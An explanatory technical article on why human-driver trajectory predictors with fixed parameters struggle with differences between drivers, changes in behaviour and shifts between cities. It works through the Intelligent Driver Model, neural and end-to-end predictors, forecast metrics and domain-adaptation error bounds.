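# Why human-driver trajectory predictors with fixed parameters fail across drivers and scenarios, and why this matters for autonomous-vehicle safety

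## What a trajectory predictor does and what "fixed parameters" means

A trajectory predictor is software that forecasts where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds. Autonomous vehicles depend on these forecasts because a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second and needs nearly three seconds to stop under firm braking, so a path that is clear now may not be clear when the vehicle gets there. The predictor takes the recent motion of surrounding vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, usually together with a map, and returns their expected positions. Engineers set its internal numbers, called parameters, before deployment. In the usual design, the parameters are fixed, meaning they stay the same for every driver and every street until the next software release.

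Human drivers differ from one another, change their habits and act partly by chance, and the roads a vehicle drives on always differ somewhat from those in the predictor's training data. Measuring how much this weakens the forecast requires different evidence from measuring how often a weak forecast leads to an unsafe manoeuvre.

### One forecast, from sensors to planned path

Suppose a car is waiting at the mouth of a side road while an autonomous vehicle approaches along the main road. The vehicle's cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) detect the car. Perception software draws a box around it, labels it a car, and links the boxes from moment to moment into a track of positions, headings and speeds. The predictor takes as input the last few seconds of that track, the tracks of the car's neighbours, and the lanes, stop signs and crossings on the map.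 It returns one or more future paths for the car.

The planner then chooses a path for the vehicle. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), which presents a dataset of 250,000 recorded traffic scenes from six American cities, describes forecasts as the primary inputs to this step. The planner keeps the vehicle's speed if the waiting car is forecast to stay put, and brakes or moves over if it is forecast to pull out.

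The cycle runs again a fraction of a second later on fresh sensor data. This corrects many errors, because a forecast that a car will stay put is replaced soon after the car moves. But if the error is discovered when the automated vehicle has less than its stopping distance left, the new forecast comes too late for it to stop in time.

Public datasets for training and comparing these models differ considerably in how much history they provide and how far ahead the model must predict. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* contest rules require models to predict the positions of up to eight road users over eight seconds from one second of history. *ITPNet* (2024) gives the customary split for two older datasets, and *Mind the Noise* (2026) still uses the split that Wilson and colleagues set, with five seconds of history and six of prediction.

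| Dataset | History | Forecast | Samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 2 s | 3 s | 10 |
| nuScenes | 2 s | 6 s | 2 |
| Yandex Shifts | 5 s | 5 s | 5 |
| Argoverse 2 | 5 s | 6 s | 10 |
| Waymo Open Motion | 1 s | 8 s | 10 |

These histories are cleaner than those available to a moving car. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, which introduced the Waymo dataset, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) built the tracks with an offline labelling system that could use the whole recording, including what happened after the moment of the forecast. They wanted researchers to be able to study behaviour without sensor noise, so benchmark errors leave out part of the error on the road. Histories on the road can also be much shorter. *ITPNet* forecasts from only two observed positions, about all that is available when another car has just come into view.

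### Formulas with a few parameters

The older family of predictors consists of formulas for how a driver responds to the car ahead. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, published in 2000 to explain traffic jams on German motorways. It gives the acceleration of a following car from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car in front, and the closing speed $\Delta v$ (positive when the follower is faster):

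$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The first two terms in the bracket describe a driver on an empty road, who accelerates hard at low speed and eases off on nearing the preferred speed. The last term is the brake. It grows as the actual gap $s$ shrinks below the desired gap $s^*$, and $s^*$ itself lengthens when the driver is closing in on the car ahead. The five parameters all have a plain meaning:

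| Parameter | Meaning | Typical value in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 120 km/h |
| $T$ | time gap the driver keeps to the car ahead | 1.6 s |
| $s_0$ | distance kept when both cars stand still | 2 m |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| $b$ | comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² |

A program turns the formula into a forecast by computing the following car's acceleration, updating its speed and position for the next tenth of a second, and repeating, with some assumption about what the leading car will do. If both cars travel at 50 km/h, 20 metres apart, the typical values give a desired gap of 24.2 metres, so the follower brakes gently, at 0.36 m/s². Changing only the time gap, from 1.6 to 1.0 seconds, reduces the desired gap to 15.9 metres, and the follower accelerates at 0.25 m/s² instead of braking.

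Treiber and colleagues wrote the equation with separate parameters for each vehicle but, for simplicity, gave all vehicles the same values. This was enough to reproduce the main patterns of congestion, though they expected that matching the data more closely would require different types of driver. Separate parameters matter more when a vehicle must avoid one particular car than when the goal is to explain traffic jams.

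Fitting the IDM means searching for the five parameter values that best reproduce a recording. Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, used three recordings of city driving in Stuttgart, each 250 to 400 seconds long, from a car with a forward radar. They replayed the leading car as recorded, simulated the follower with the IDM, and measured the difference between the simulated and real gaps. A genetic algorithm searched for the best values by repeatedly combining and slightly changing the better parameter sets until the best score stopped improving. The remaining errors were between 11% and 29%, and the best values differed between recordings. A recording can determine only the parameters that affect the driving it contains. In two of the three recordings, the follower never had an open road, so almost any high desired speed fit equally well,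 and the search settled on the upper limit of about 250 km/h.

The IDM returns a single path along a single lane. It does not predict whether the car at the side road will go or wait, which the driver decides before any car-following begins.

### Networks with millions of weights

The newer family learns such decisions from data. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and simple nonlinear steps, and its parameters, called weights, have no individual meaning. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) compared four widely used predictors with 1.5 million to 27.2 million weights. They had reduced the largest from 60 million to save computation.

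Early networks received the scene as a picture from above, with lanes and past tracks drawn in. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, trace the move away from such pictures, which take a lot of computation and lose whatever one object hides behind another. Later models take lane edges, crossings and tracks as sets of short line segments and learn how the pieces relate. Ettinger and colleagues measured how much the map, traffic lights and other road users improve predictions on Waymo's data. When their network read only the vehicle's own motion, the best of its six predictions missed the true path by 2.63 metres on average. With the other information added, the figure fell to 1.34 metres. A baseline that assumes constant velocity missed by 11 metres, though it made only one prediction.

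A trajectory predictor normally outputs several possible paths. *MotionLM* (2023), which presents a network that treats motion as a language model treats words, explains that the Waymo benchmark requires six paths for each road user, each with a likelihood. For the car at the side road, these might include waiting, creeping, and pulling out at various speeds.

Fitting a network, usually called training, works like fitting the IDM but on a far larger scale. The program runs a recorded history through the network, compares the output with what the road user did next, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over hundreds of thousands of scenes. The recordings contain the right answers, so nobody has to write them down. During training, Ettinger and colleagues scored only the path, out of six, that was closest to what the road user did. Without such a rule, the six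 paths tend to converge on one average. If some drivers wait at a junction and others go, that average is a slow roll into the junction, which neither group does.

### When the parameters freeze and when they change

After training, every vehicle in the fleet loads the same weights, and from then on only the inputs change. A fixed-parameter predictor can still respond to an individual driver, because its inputs include the car's recent track, which shows, for example, whether the car is creeping forward or stopped. But it cannot learn from its own errors on that driver. If it predicts nine times in a row that the car will brake earlier than it does, it makes the tenth prediction with the same weights. It has evidence of the earlier errors only from driving within its history window, which is one second long in the Waymo benchmark.

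Wang, Hu and Liu (2021), in *Online Adaptation of Neural Network Models by Modified Extended Kalman Filter*, argue for updating parameters while the predictor is in use. Their predictor compares its forecast of the past few steps with what the driver did and corrects some of its weights before forecasting again. This method, called online adaptation, is the main alternative to fixed parameters.

Companies do replace the parameters, but more slowly, by releasing new versions of the model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the cycle. An automatic critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, engineers' tools generate better alternatives, the driving model trains on them, and simulation tests the result. The new version goes on the road only after the company's safety process finds no unreasonable risk. Freezing the parameters between releases ensures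 that the model on the road is the one that passed the tests, whereas a model that updates itself in traffic drifts away from the tested version. But an encounter at a side road lasts seconds, and a release can only train the fleet on drivers in general.

### Systems in which prediction is no longer a separate part

Many systems of 2025 and 2026 have moved away from the modular chain of perception, prediction and planning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that separate modules are trained for separate targets, so a predictor can score well on its own test and still produce futures that the planner cannot use. An end-to-end system trains all or most of the chain to produce the final driving path. The survey stresses that many such systems keep internal stages. UniAD, an influential research design, still detects, tracks, maps and predicts,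 but trains all of these stages to improve the plan.

Waymo's system is in this middle ground. Its encoders turn sensor data into a shared internal description, and one decoder produces both the forecasts for other road users and the vehicle's own path. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows "driving actions" and "agent predictions" as two outputs of the same block. Waymo uses large models to train smaller ones that fit on the vehicle, and a separate onboard layer checks each path before the car follows it.

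NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a model that takes camera images and the car's own recent motion, writes a short text linking a driving decision to its causes, and outputs the car's own path for about the next six seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. One cycle took 99 milliseconds in road tests. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the last stage, which starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a sequence of accelerations and curvatures. The model never has to output a path for the car at the side road. The written reasoning may mention that car, but it doesn't give a position that can be checked against the recording.

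Lambert (2026), in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*, reports that the ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Alpamayo, which uses this design, for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, with data collection due to start in Madrid in 2027. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 (Nikkei Business, 2026), in *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, the version Nvidia announced in August 2026 has 34 billion parameters, which the company compresses to about 2 billion for the car. Nvidia also pairs Alpamayo with a conventional driving system, and an arbitration layer chooses between the paths the two propose.

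End-to-end models still have the problem of fixed parameters, because their weights don't change between releases. The path such a model plans past the side road also depends on an implicit guess about the waiting driver. That guess is harder to find and score, which is one reason most of the evidence on driver differences comes from models that forecast other cars explicitly.

### How researchers score a forecast

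Most scores are based on displacement error, the distance in metres between the predicted and true positions at one moment. Its average over the whole forecast is the average displacement error (ADE), and its value at the last moment is the final displacement error (FDE). When a model predicts several paths, researchers usually report minADE and minFDE, the errors of the closest path, commonly out of six. On an ordinary random split of Waymo's data, the best of the four models that Navarro and colleagues tested had a minADE of 0.89 metres and a minFDE of 2.33 metres.

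The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path ends near enough to the road user's actual position. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* sets the limits at 1 metre sideways and 2 metres lengthwise after three seconds, rising to 3 and 6 metres after eight. It halves them for road users that start at walking pace or slower.

Suppose now that the car at the side road pulls out briskly, and that after one, two and three seconds it has moved 1, 4 and 9 metres. The predictor had offered six paths:

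| Predicted path | Probability | Distance moved after 1, 2, 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the line | 0.70 | 0, 0, 0 m | 4.7 m | 9.0 m |
| Creeps, then stops | 0.10 | 0.5, 1, 1 m | 3.8 m | 8.0 m |
| Keeps creeping | 0.06 | 0.5, 1.5, 3 m | 3.0 m | 6.0 m |
| Pulls out gently | 0.05 | 0.5, 2, 4.5 m | 2.3 m | 4.5 m |
| Pulls out briskly | 0.05 | 1, 3.7, 8.4 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m |
| Pulls out hard | 0.04 | 1.5, 6, 13.5 m | 2.3 m | 4.5 m |

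The forecast has excellent scores, with a minADE of 0.3 metres, a minFDE of 0.6 metres and no miss, even though the model gave a 70% probability to the car staying still. A planner that relied on the most probable forecast would have kept driving towards a car that was by then nine metres into its path. Ettinger and colleagues showed the same weakness on real data, where minADE "artificially improves" when a model is allowed to offer more paths, regardless of the confidence it assigns to them.

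Other measures take the probabilities into account. One weights each path's error by the path's probability, which in the example gives an ADE of about 4.1 metres. Another is likelihood, the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the model had assigned to what the driver then did. Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction*, the task description for the Shifts dataset, uses both, taking the negative logarithm of the likelihood so that lower is better. In the example the true behaviour had a probability of roughly 0.05, for a score of 3.0; a model that gave it 0.70 would have scored 0.36. Waymo ranks entries in its contest by a precision measure that penalises wrong paths that were given high probability, but papers still quote minADE and minFDE most readily.

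Collision rate needs the most care because it can mean several things. For forecasts, it usually means how often predicted paths run into other road users, which tests whether the forecast is physically sensible. Waymo's version, the overlap rate, uses only the most confident path. In the example, that path has the car standing still behind the line, where it overlaps nothing, so the dangerous forecast gets a perfect score on this metric too. For a planner, collision rate means how often the vehicle's own path hits something, either in a replay of recorded traffic or in a simulation where other road users react.

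That last difference separates open-loop from closed-loop tests. An open-loop test compares the model's outputs with a recording, so they cannot change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on its forecasts and the scene changes in response. Fong and colleagues recount a warning about open-loop scores from planning research, in which a planner given only its own car's past and present motion, and no information about other traffic, matched the best published results on nuScenes.

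### Four difficulties at one side road

A moment earlier on the side road, the car has started to creep. Its nose is half a metre over the line, it is moving at less than walking pace, and the driver has a gap of five seconds before the autonomous vehicle arrives. The case is realistic, since a Zoox robotaxi's collision in Las Vegas in 2025 followed a wrong forecast for a car coming from the side. Whether the driver pulls out depends on things that the car's track does not show.

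Heterogeneity means lasting differences between drivers in the same situation. For example, one driver takes every five-second gap while another lets them all pass, though their tracks may have been identical before they reached a gap.

After waiting two minutes with a queue behind, the cautious driver accepts a gap that would have looked too short at the start. This is time variation, a change in one person's behaviour over minutes or between situations. A predictor that had learned this driver's habits at the start of the wait would now be out of date.

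The same driver, at the same line with the same gap and the same wait, sometimes goes and sometimes does not. Stochasticity is the variation that remains unpredictable even when the driver and the situation are known. The right forecast here is a calibrated probability for each outcome, which will look wrong on many single occasions. What counts as stochastic depends partly on the sensors. A driver's glance to the left can inform the forecast if the system detects head movement, but its effect looks random to a system that tracks only bounding boxes.

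Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data in use, and it has more to do with the place than with the individual driver. Suppose a predictor is trained in towns where drivers creep forward to get a better view and then stop, and is then used in a city where drivers creep forward to claim the gap. These drivers are ordinary by local standards, but the forecast will be wrong about most of them, in the same direction each time. Differences between cities can be large. Wilson and colleagues found 15 times as many motorcycles and mopeds in Miami as in wintertime Detroit. The Shifts dataset includes distribution shift on purpose. Its training data contain no rain or snow, and its test data add both, along with cities absent from the training data.

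Wang and colleagues named all four difficulties in 2021, but they gave stochasticity and time variation together as reasons for parameters that change during driving. Updating parameters can track a driver whose habits drift, but it can't help predict a decision that could have gone either way, and a model that updates on such decisions is fitting noise. A single wrong forecast at the side road could have any of the four causes. Telling them apart requires observing the same driver many times, many drivers at the same junction, and a junction from outside the training data.

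## The theoretical argument: what one set of parameters can and cannot represent

Wang and colleagues argued in 2021 that predictors should be updated during driving, because training on many drivers teaches a model how they behave on average. Training data come from a limited pool of drivers, so a model can learn the common pattern and still miss the differences between individuals. One person also behaves differently in different circumstances, which Wang and colleagues said requires "dynamic parameters rather than fixed ones". They added that accuracy can drop a lot when the place or the data differ only slightly from training.

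The weakest part of the argument is the inference that parameters must change because circumstances do. A fixed formula can represent a driver who brakes in one situation and accelerates in another. The IDM does both with the same five parameters because it takes speed, gap and closing speed as inputs. But a fixed formula can't produce two different outputs for the same input. The argument therefore depends on how much drivers still differ when the input is the same, and on how much of that difference could be predicted at all.

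### Variation within drivers and between them

Let $Y$ be a car's position along its lane a few seconds from now, and let $x$ be everything the predictor takes as input. A fixed-parameter predictor that returns one position is a function $f(x)$. Its expected squared error on a given input is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(x))^2\mid x\big]=\big(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)$$

The best choice of $f(x)$ is the mean of $Y$, which makes the squared difference on the right zero and leaves only the variance. More data or more weights cannot reduce that variance while the input stays the same.

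The law of total variance splits what is left. Let $\theta$ be the driver's type, meaning any lasting trait that affects the driving and isn't in $x$. The distance of $Y$ from the overall mean is the distance of $Y$ from the mean for that type, plus the distance of the type's mean from the overall mean. If we square this sum and average it, the cross term vanishes, because within each type the deviations of $Y$ from the type's own mean cancel out. That gives

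$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x,\theta)\mid x\big]}_{\text{within drivers}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,\theta]\mid x\big)}_{\text{between drivers}}$$

The within-driver part is irreducible because it would remain even if the predictor had the driver's exact type as an input. The between-driver part arises because drivers differ, and it disappears once the type is an input.

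Suppose an approaching car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 20 metres from the point where its lane crosses the autonomous vehicle's path. Half of drivers brake steadily and stop at that point, and half continue at the same speed. After four seconds the car has moved either 20 or 40 metres. The best single forecast is 30 metres, which is 10 metres out for every driver, so the variance is 100 m². This variance is entirely between drivers, because each type is perfectly predictable in this example. The averaged path slows gently and passes the crossing point after about 2.3 seconds, which no driver does. If the final positions within each type also varied with a standard deviation of 2 metres, that would add 4 m² of variance within drivers.

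Now suppose the car's recent track shows it slowing slightly, as nine in ten stopping drivers do and one in ten continuing drivers do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the driver will stop rises from 50% to 90%. When two outcomes are 20 metres apart and one has probability $p$, the variance is $400\,p(1-p)$, so it falls from 100 to 36 m².

Drivers can also change their minds. If the driver switches type with probability 0.2 after giving that evidence, the chance of stopping is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the variance rises to about 77 m².

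| Information about the driver | Chance of stopping | Best single forecast | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 30 m | 100 m² |
| Track makes stopping 90% likely | 0.90 | 22 m | 36 m² |
| Same track, driver may switch (0.2) | 0.74 | 25.2 m | 77 m² |
| Driver certainly a stopping type, may switch (0.2) | 0.80 | 24 m | 64 m² |

With switching, even perfect knowledge of the type leaves a mean squared error of 64 m² of the original 100. Switching therefore makes some otherwise removable error impossible to remove. A predictor that ignores the switching and keeps forecasting 22 metres has a mean squared error of about 87 m², which is worse than the table shows.

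The same averaging affects models fitted to real recordings. Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior*, give the example of a driver closing in on a slower car, who may ease off, briefly hold speed, or speed up to change lanes, all in the same traffic state. Fitting one set of IDM parameters to all these responses pulls the model towards their average. They instead use several parameter sets, one for each regime, such as aggressive acceleration or steady following, with probabilities of switching between regimes. They fitted this model to the highD recordings of German motorway traffic.

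All the parameters in their model, including the switching probabilities, can stay constant after fitting, while the estimate of which regime the driver is in changes. In their experiments, though, they inferred the regime at each moment from the whole recording, including later data that a moving vehicle would not yet have.

### How frozen weights can infer a driver's type

The strongest objection to Wang and colleagues generalises this idea. A neural network with memory can store information about a driver in its activations, the numbers it recomputes at each step, while its weights stay fixed. The idea goes back at least to 1990. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes an influential 2001 version by Hochreiter and colleagues, who gave a network the correct answer to the previous step as an extra input. After training, the network could improve at a new task with its weights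 fixed. Trajectory predictors routinely receive this input, because the latest observed positions are the correct answers to their previous forecasts.

Ordinary training encourages this kind of inference even without driver labels. Suppose each training sequence comes from a driver of unknown type, and the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to what happened next. The model with the lowest expected loss is then a Bayesian mixture, which combines the predictions for all types, weighting each type by how common it is in training and how well it explains the sequence so far.

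Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether real networks come close to this ideal on ten prediction tasks simple enough to have an exact Bayesian solution. Each task had hidden quantities that changed from one 20-step sequence to the next. The trained networks made almost the same predictions as the exact solution. The researchers could also translate the networks' memory into the running tallies that the Bayesian method keeps, and back.

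*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) tests a harder case, closer to a driver who changes habits. Its networks predicted sequences of 256 zeros and ones in which the probability of a one jumped at unannounced moments. In the best of ten training runs, almost every type of network came close to the optimal predictor for the kind of jumps in its training data. So fixed weights don't rule out tracking a hidden type or detecting when it changes.

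Genewein and colleagues also proved that a model without memory cannot in general match the Bayesian mixture, however large it is, because the correct mixture weights depend on what has already happened. The proof extends to models that receive only a fixed number of recent steps, such as a trajectory predictor with a one-second history, although the researchers expect longer windows to give much better approximations. Whether a frozen network can adapt to a driver depends more on how much of that driver's past behavior it receives as input than on how many parameters it has.

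Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference*, applied the idea to a simulated T-junction. They generated about 696,000 trajectories from IDM drivers of two types. Aggressive drivers kept shorter gaps, preferred higher speeds and did not yield to the autonomous vehicle, while conservative drivers yielded. A network learned, without labels, to compress each trajectory into two numbers and reconstruct it from them. With the network's weights frozen, a simple classifier identified the driver type from those two numbers 98.08% of the time, compared with only 60.22% using features from an earlier method. The earlier method had learned to predict each action from the current state alone, so its features captured short-term accelerations and missed the lasting trait. A network with memory may therefore fail to learn driver types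 if its training task does little to reward learning them.

Other designs make the inference more explicit. *Quantifying and Modeling Driving Styles in Trajectory Forecasting* (2025) presents a predictor that classifies a driver's style from past motion, looks up a set of learned numbers for that style and road setting, and adds them to its description of the scene. *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context* (2025) presents a predictor of people's paths that also takes in selected examples of earlier motion from the same place. These give it evidence beyond the current track, again with no change to its parameters.

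Updating parameters is also similar to remembering past behaviour. In the method of Wang and colleagues, each new set of parameters depends only on the previous set and on recent forecast errors. The starting parameters and the update rule together form one fixed procedure that turns a driver's observed past into a forecast, as a network with memory does. A change in a driver's behaviour therefore does not imply that the weights must change.

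### Short histories, unfamiliar types and changes of mind

A single encounter provides little evidence for inferring a driver's behavior from history. For comparison, Genewein and colleagues used standard rules, one of which estimates the probability of an event as $(c+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$ after it has happened $c$ times in $n$ trials. If a driver has let four gaps pass out of four, the estimated probability of letting the next one pass is 0.9, compared with 0.75 if the driver has let one pass out of one. An autonomous vehicle rarely sees the same driver make four such decisions, and the input to Wang and colleagues' predictor covers only one second.

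The predictor must then rely on small differences in motion. In the example, a stopping driver who has braked for 0.2 seconds has lost 0.5 m/s and is 5 centimetres behind a continuing one, a difference that sensor noise can hide. After one second the gap is a much clearer 1.25 metres, but by then the car is about 11 metres from the crossing point. Even in Liu and colleagues' noise-free simulation, very short trajectories from the two types overlapped.

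Driver types missing from the training data are a separate problem. In a Bayesian mixture, a type that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever the driver does, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting weight by the likelihood of the observed behavior. The predictor will therefore represent an unfamiliar driver as a blend of familiar ones. Genewein and colleagues found a mild version of this problem when they tested networks on sequences whose jumps followed a different pattern from those in training. The networks no longer performed optimally, and the exact Bayesian methods also lost accuracy when their assumptions were wrong. Liu and colleagues tested on new cases, but only from the same two simulated types they had trained on.

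Training is also not guaranteed to produce the exact Bayesian prediction. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), no known theorem ensures this, though in practice networks often come close. Those close matches are on problems with known exact solutions, and nobody has an exact solution for city traffic to compare a trajectory predictor with.

When a driver changes type, old evidence misleads the predictor until new evidence outweighs it. A good predictor therefore gives older evidence less weight, as in the table row where the probability of stopping drops from 0.90 to 0.74. Liu and colleagues assumed that each driver's type stays constant during an episode, so their result doesn't show how well the method would work if a driver changed type partway through.

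Updating the parameters doesn't solve all of these problems. An update still relies on a short history, and it goes out of date when the driver changes their mind. It may do better with unfamiliar types of driver, because new weights can produce behaviour that the original weights would not have produced for any history, but it can still fit noise.

### Several paths avoid averaging but still need the right weights

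Modern predictors can also avoid averaging by returning several paths. In the example, a predictor can return both 20 and 40 metres. One of the two will be right for either kind of driver, so the predictor's minFDE is zero.

Scoring only the predicted path closest to the recorded one during training, as Ettinger and colleagues did, keeps the predicted paths from merging into an average. *Multiple Future Prediction Leveraging Synthetic Trajectories* (2020) also reports this merging problem. But each recording still contains only one future, and *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attributes two persistent faults to this, near-duplicate paths and unreliable rankings of which path is most likely.

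Training on the closest path can also distort the probabilities. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, studied models that draw $N$ random paths and learn from the best one. Drawing one more path where many already lie reduces the error only slightly. A path in a sparsely covered region is seldom the closest, but when it is, it prevents a large error. Giving unlikely futures too much weight therefore lowers the loss. They proved that for large $N$ the density that minimizes this loss is roughly proportional to the square root of the true probability density. When they tried different powers of a bell curve with 256 draws, a power of 0.5 gave the lowest loss, consistent with the proof.

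This could affect a planner considerably. If stopping is truly nine times as likely as continuing, and the two groups of paths are equally spread out, taking the square root makes stopping only three times as likely, so a 90:10 split becomes 75:25. With a single draw, the model tends towards the average path instead. The result does not directly apply to networks that return six fixed paths, which usually learn a separate probability for each path.

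Probabilities that are correct for drivers as a whole can be of little use for one driver. In the example, equal weights on stopping and continuing are calibrated because half of drivers do each, but if each driver always does the same thing, those weights are wrong for every individual. Several weighted paths can thus treat differences between drivers as chance, and only information about the driver can improve the weights. If the driver's history is out of date, the weights can understate the danger. A model that ignores the 0.2 chance of switching gives the car a 10% probability of continuing when the true figure is 26%, and its minFDE is still zero.

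A planner therefore needs calibrated probabilities as well as a good set of paths. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, reports that calibration has received far less attention than other aspects of uncertainty, and that current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in novel or interactive ones. Underestimation is more worrying for safety because it leads a planner to rely too heavily on forecasts in the scenes where they are least trustworthy.

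### New situations and new responses to the same situation

Deployment data can differ from training data in two ways. The mix of situations may change while people still respond to each situation in the same way, as in a city with more roundabouts, more mopeds or heavier rain than the training data. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Alternatively, people may respond differently to the same situation, as when drivers in one city take a gap in traffic that drivers in another would let pass.

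Covariate shift is the easier problem in principle, because a single function can be right in both cities. If the training data contain at least some examples of every situation in the new city, engineers can give the rare ones more weight or collect more of them. If people in the new city respond differently to the same situations, more data from the old city will only make the model more accurate about the old response.

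Which kind of shift a predictor faces depends partly on its inputs. *Transferable and Adaptable Driving Behavior Prediction* (Wang, Hu et al., 2022) gives the example of speed limits that differ between cities. If the predictor's map includes the speed limit, drivers may respond to a 30 km/h limit in the same way everywhere, and only the mix of limits changes. If the map omits it, drivers will go at different speeds on two streets that are identical in the predictor's inputs, and the difference looks like a change in how people act. Adding an input can therefore turn an apparent change in behavior into a change in the mix of inputs, which is easier to handle. Knowing a driver's type similarly removes variation between drivers.

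### A bound on error in a new place

Machine-learning theory has a standard result on how badly a model can do outside its training conditions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives the right answer for each input, or the probability of each answer where chance plays a part. Their results are for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car will stop. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the error rate of a model $h$ in the training domain (the source), and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate in the new domain (the target). One of their bounds separates the two kinds of shift directly:

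$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+d_1(\mathcal D_S,\mathcal D_T)+\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D_S}|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D_T}|f_S-f_T|\big\}$$

Here $d_1$ measures how much the inputs differ. It is twice the largest gap between the probabilities of any one set of situations in the two domains. The last term is the average difference between the rules $f_S$ and $f_T$, taken over the inputs of whichever domain makes that average smaller.

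Suppose 90% of drivers stop in a certain situation in the training city, but only 30% stop in the same situation in a new city. A model that always predicts "stops" has an error rate of 10% in the training city and 70% in the new one. The inputs are identical, so $d_1$ is zero, and the difference between the rules is 0.6. The bound is 0.1 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.7, which equals the model's error rate in the new city.

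For real traffic, $d_1$ is hard to use because it counts every difference between the input distributions, whether or not that difference affects the forecast. No two cities have junctions with the same geometry, so $d_1$ between them can reach its maximum of 2. The bound is then useless, because an error rate cannot exceed 1 anyway. In general, $d_1$ also cannot be estimated accurately from a finite sample.

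Ben-David and colleagues' better-known bound counts only the differences that matter to the class of models in use, written $\mathcal H$:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(\mathcal D_S,\mathcal D_T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big]$$

Two models in the class may disagree more often in one domain than in the other. The divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all pairs of models. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single model in the class achieves across the two domains.

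The proof compares $h$ with that best joint model, $h^*$. In the new domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there exceeds the rate in the training domain by at most half the divergence. In the training domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and half the divergence gives the bound.

For the two cities above, the divergence is again zero. The best joint model also answers "stops", with errors of 0.1 and 0.7, so $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the bound is 0.9. Comparing only the inputs would not have revealed the problem, which appears only in $\lambda$. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise notes that matching the inputs may not be enough if no single model performs well in both domains.

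The bound is loose for several reasons. An important one for driving is chance, because the input rarely fully determines a driver's choice at a junction. Suppose nothing changes between the two cities, and half of drivers stop in each, at random. Any model has an error rate of 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the bound is 1.5 even though there has been no shift. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) accordingly describes the bounds as practical only when the input fully determines the right answer.

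The divergence is a worst case over all pairs of models, including pairs no engineer would use. Nobody can compute that worst case for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) point out in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that approximations of it are too low, so they no longer guarantee anything.

Estimating the divergence from data adds another term, which grows with the capacity of the model class. With $m'$ unlabelled scenes from each domain and a capacity of $d$ (the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns the class can fit), it is approximately

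$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')}{m'}}$$

For networks, $d$ grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. Even if $d$ only equalled the 1.5 million weights of the smallest network in Navarro and colleagues' comparison, this term would stay above 1 until $m'$ reached about a billion scenes, and Argoverse 2 has 250,000.

Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published bounds of this kind and found that none of the original papers had computed its bound in full. They then tested four on neural networks that classified handwritten digits and chest X-rays, under deliberately favourable conditions. In their standard form, all four gave upper limits on the error rate above 100%, which are uninformative. Some became informative when the researchers used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the calculation. These tasks assume that the right answer for a given image stays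 the same across domains, and a similar assumption is doubtful for drivers in different cities.

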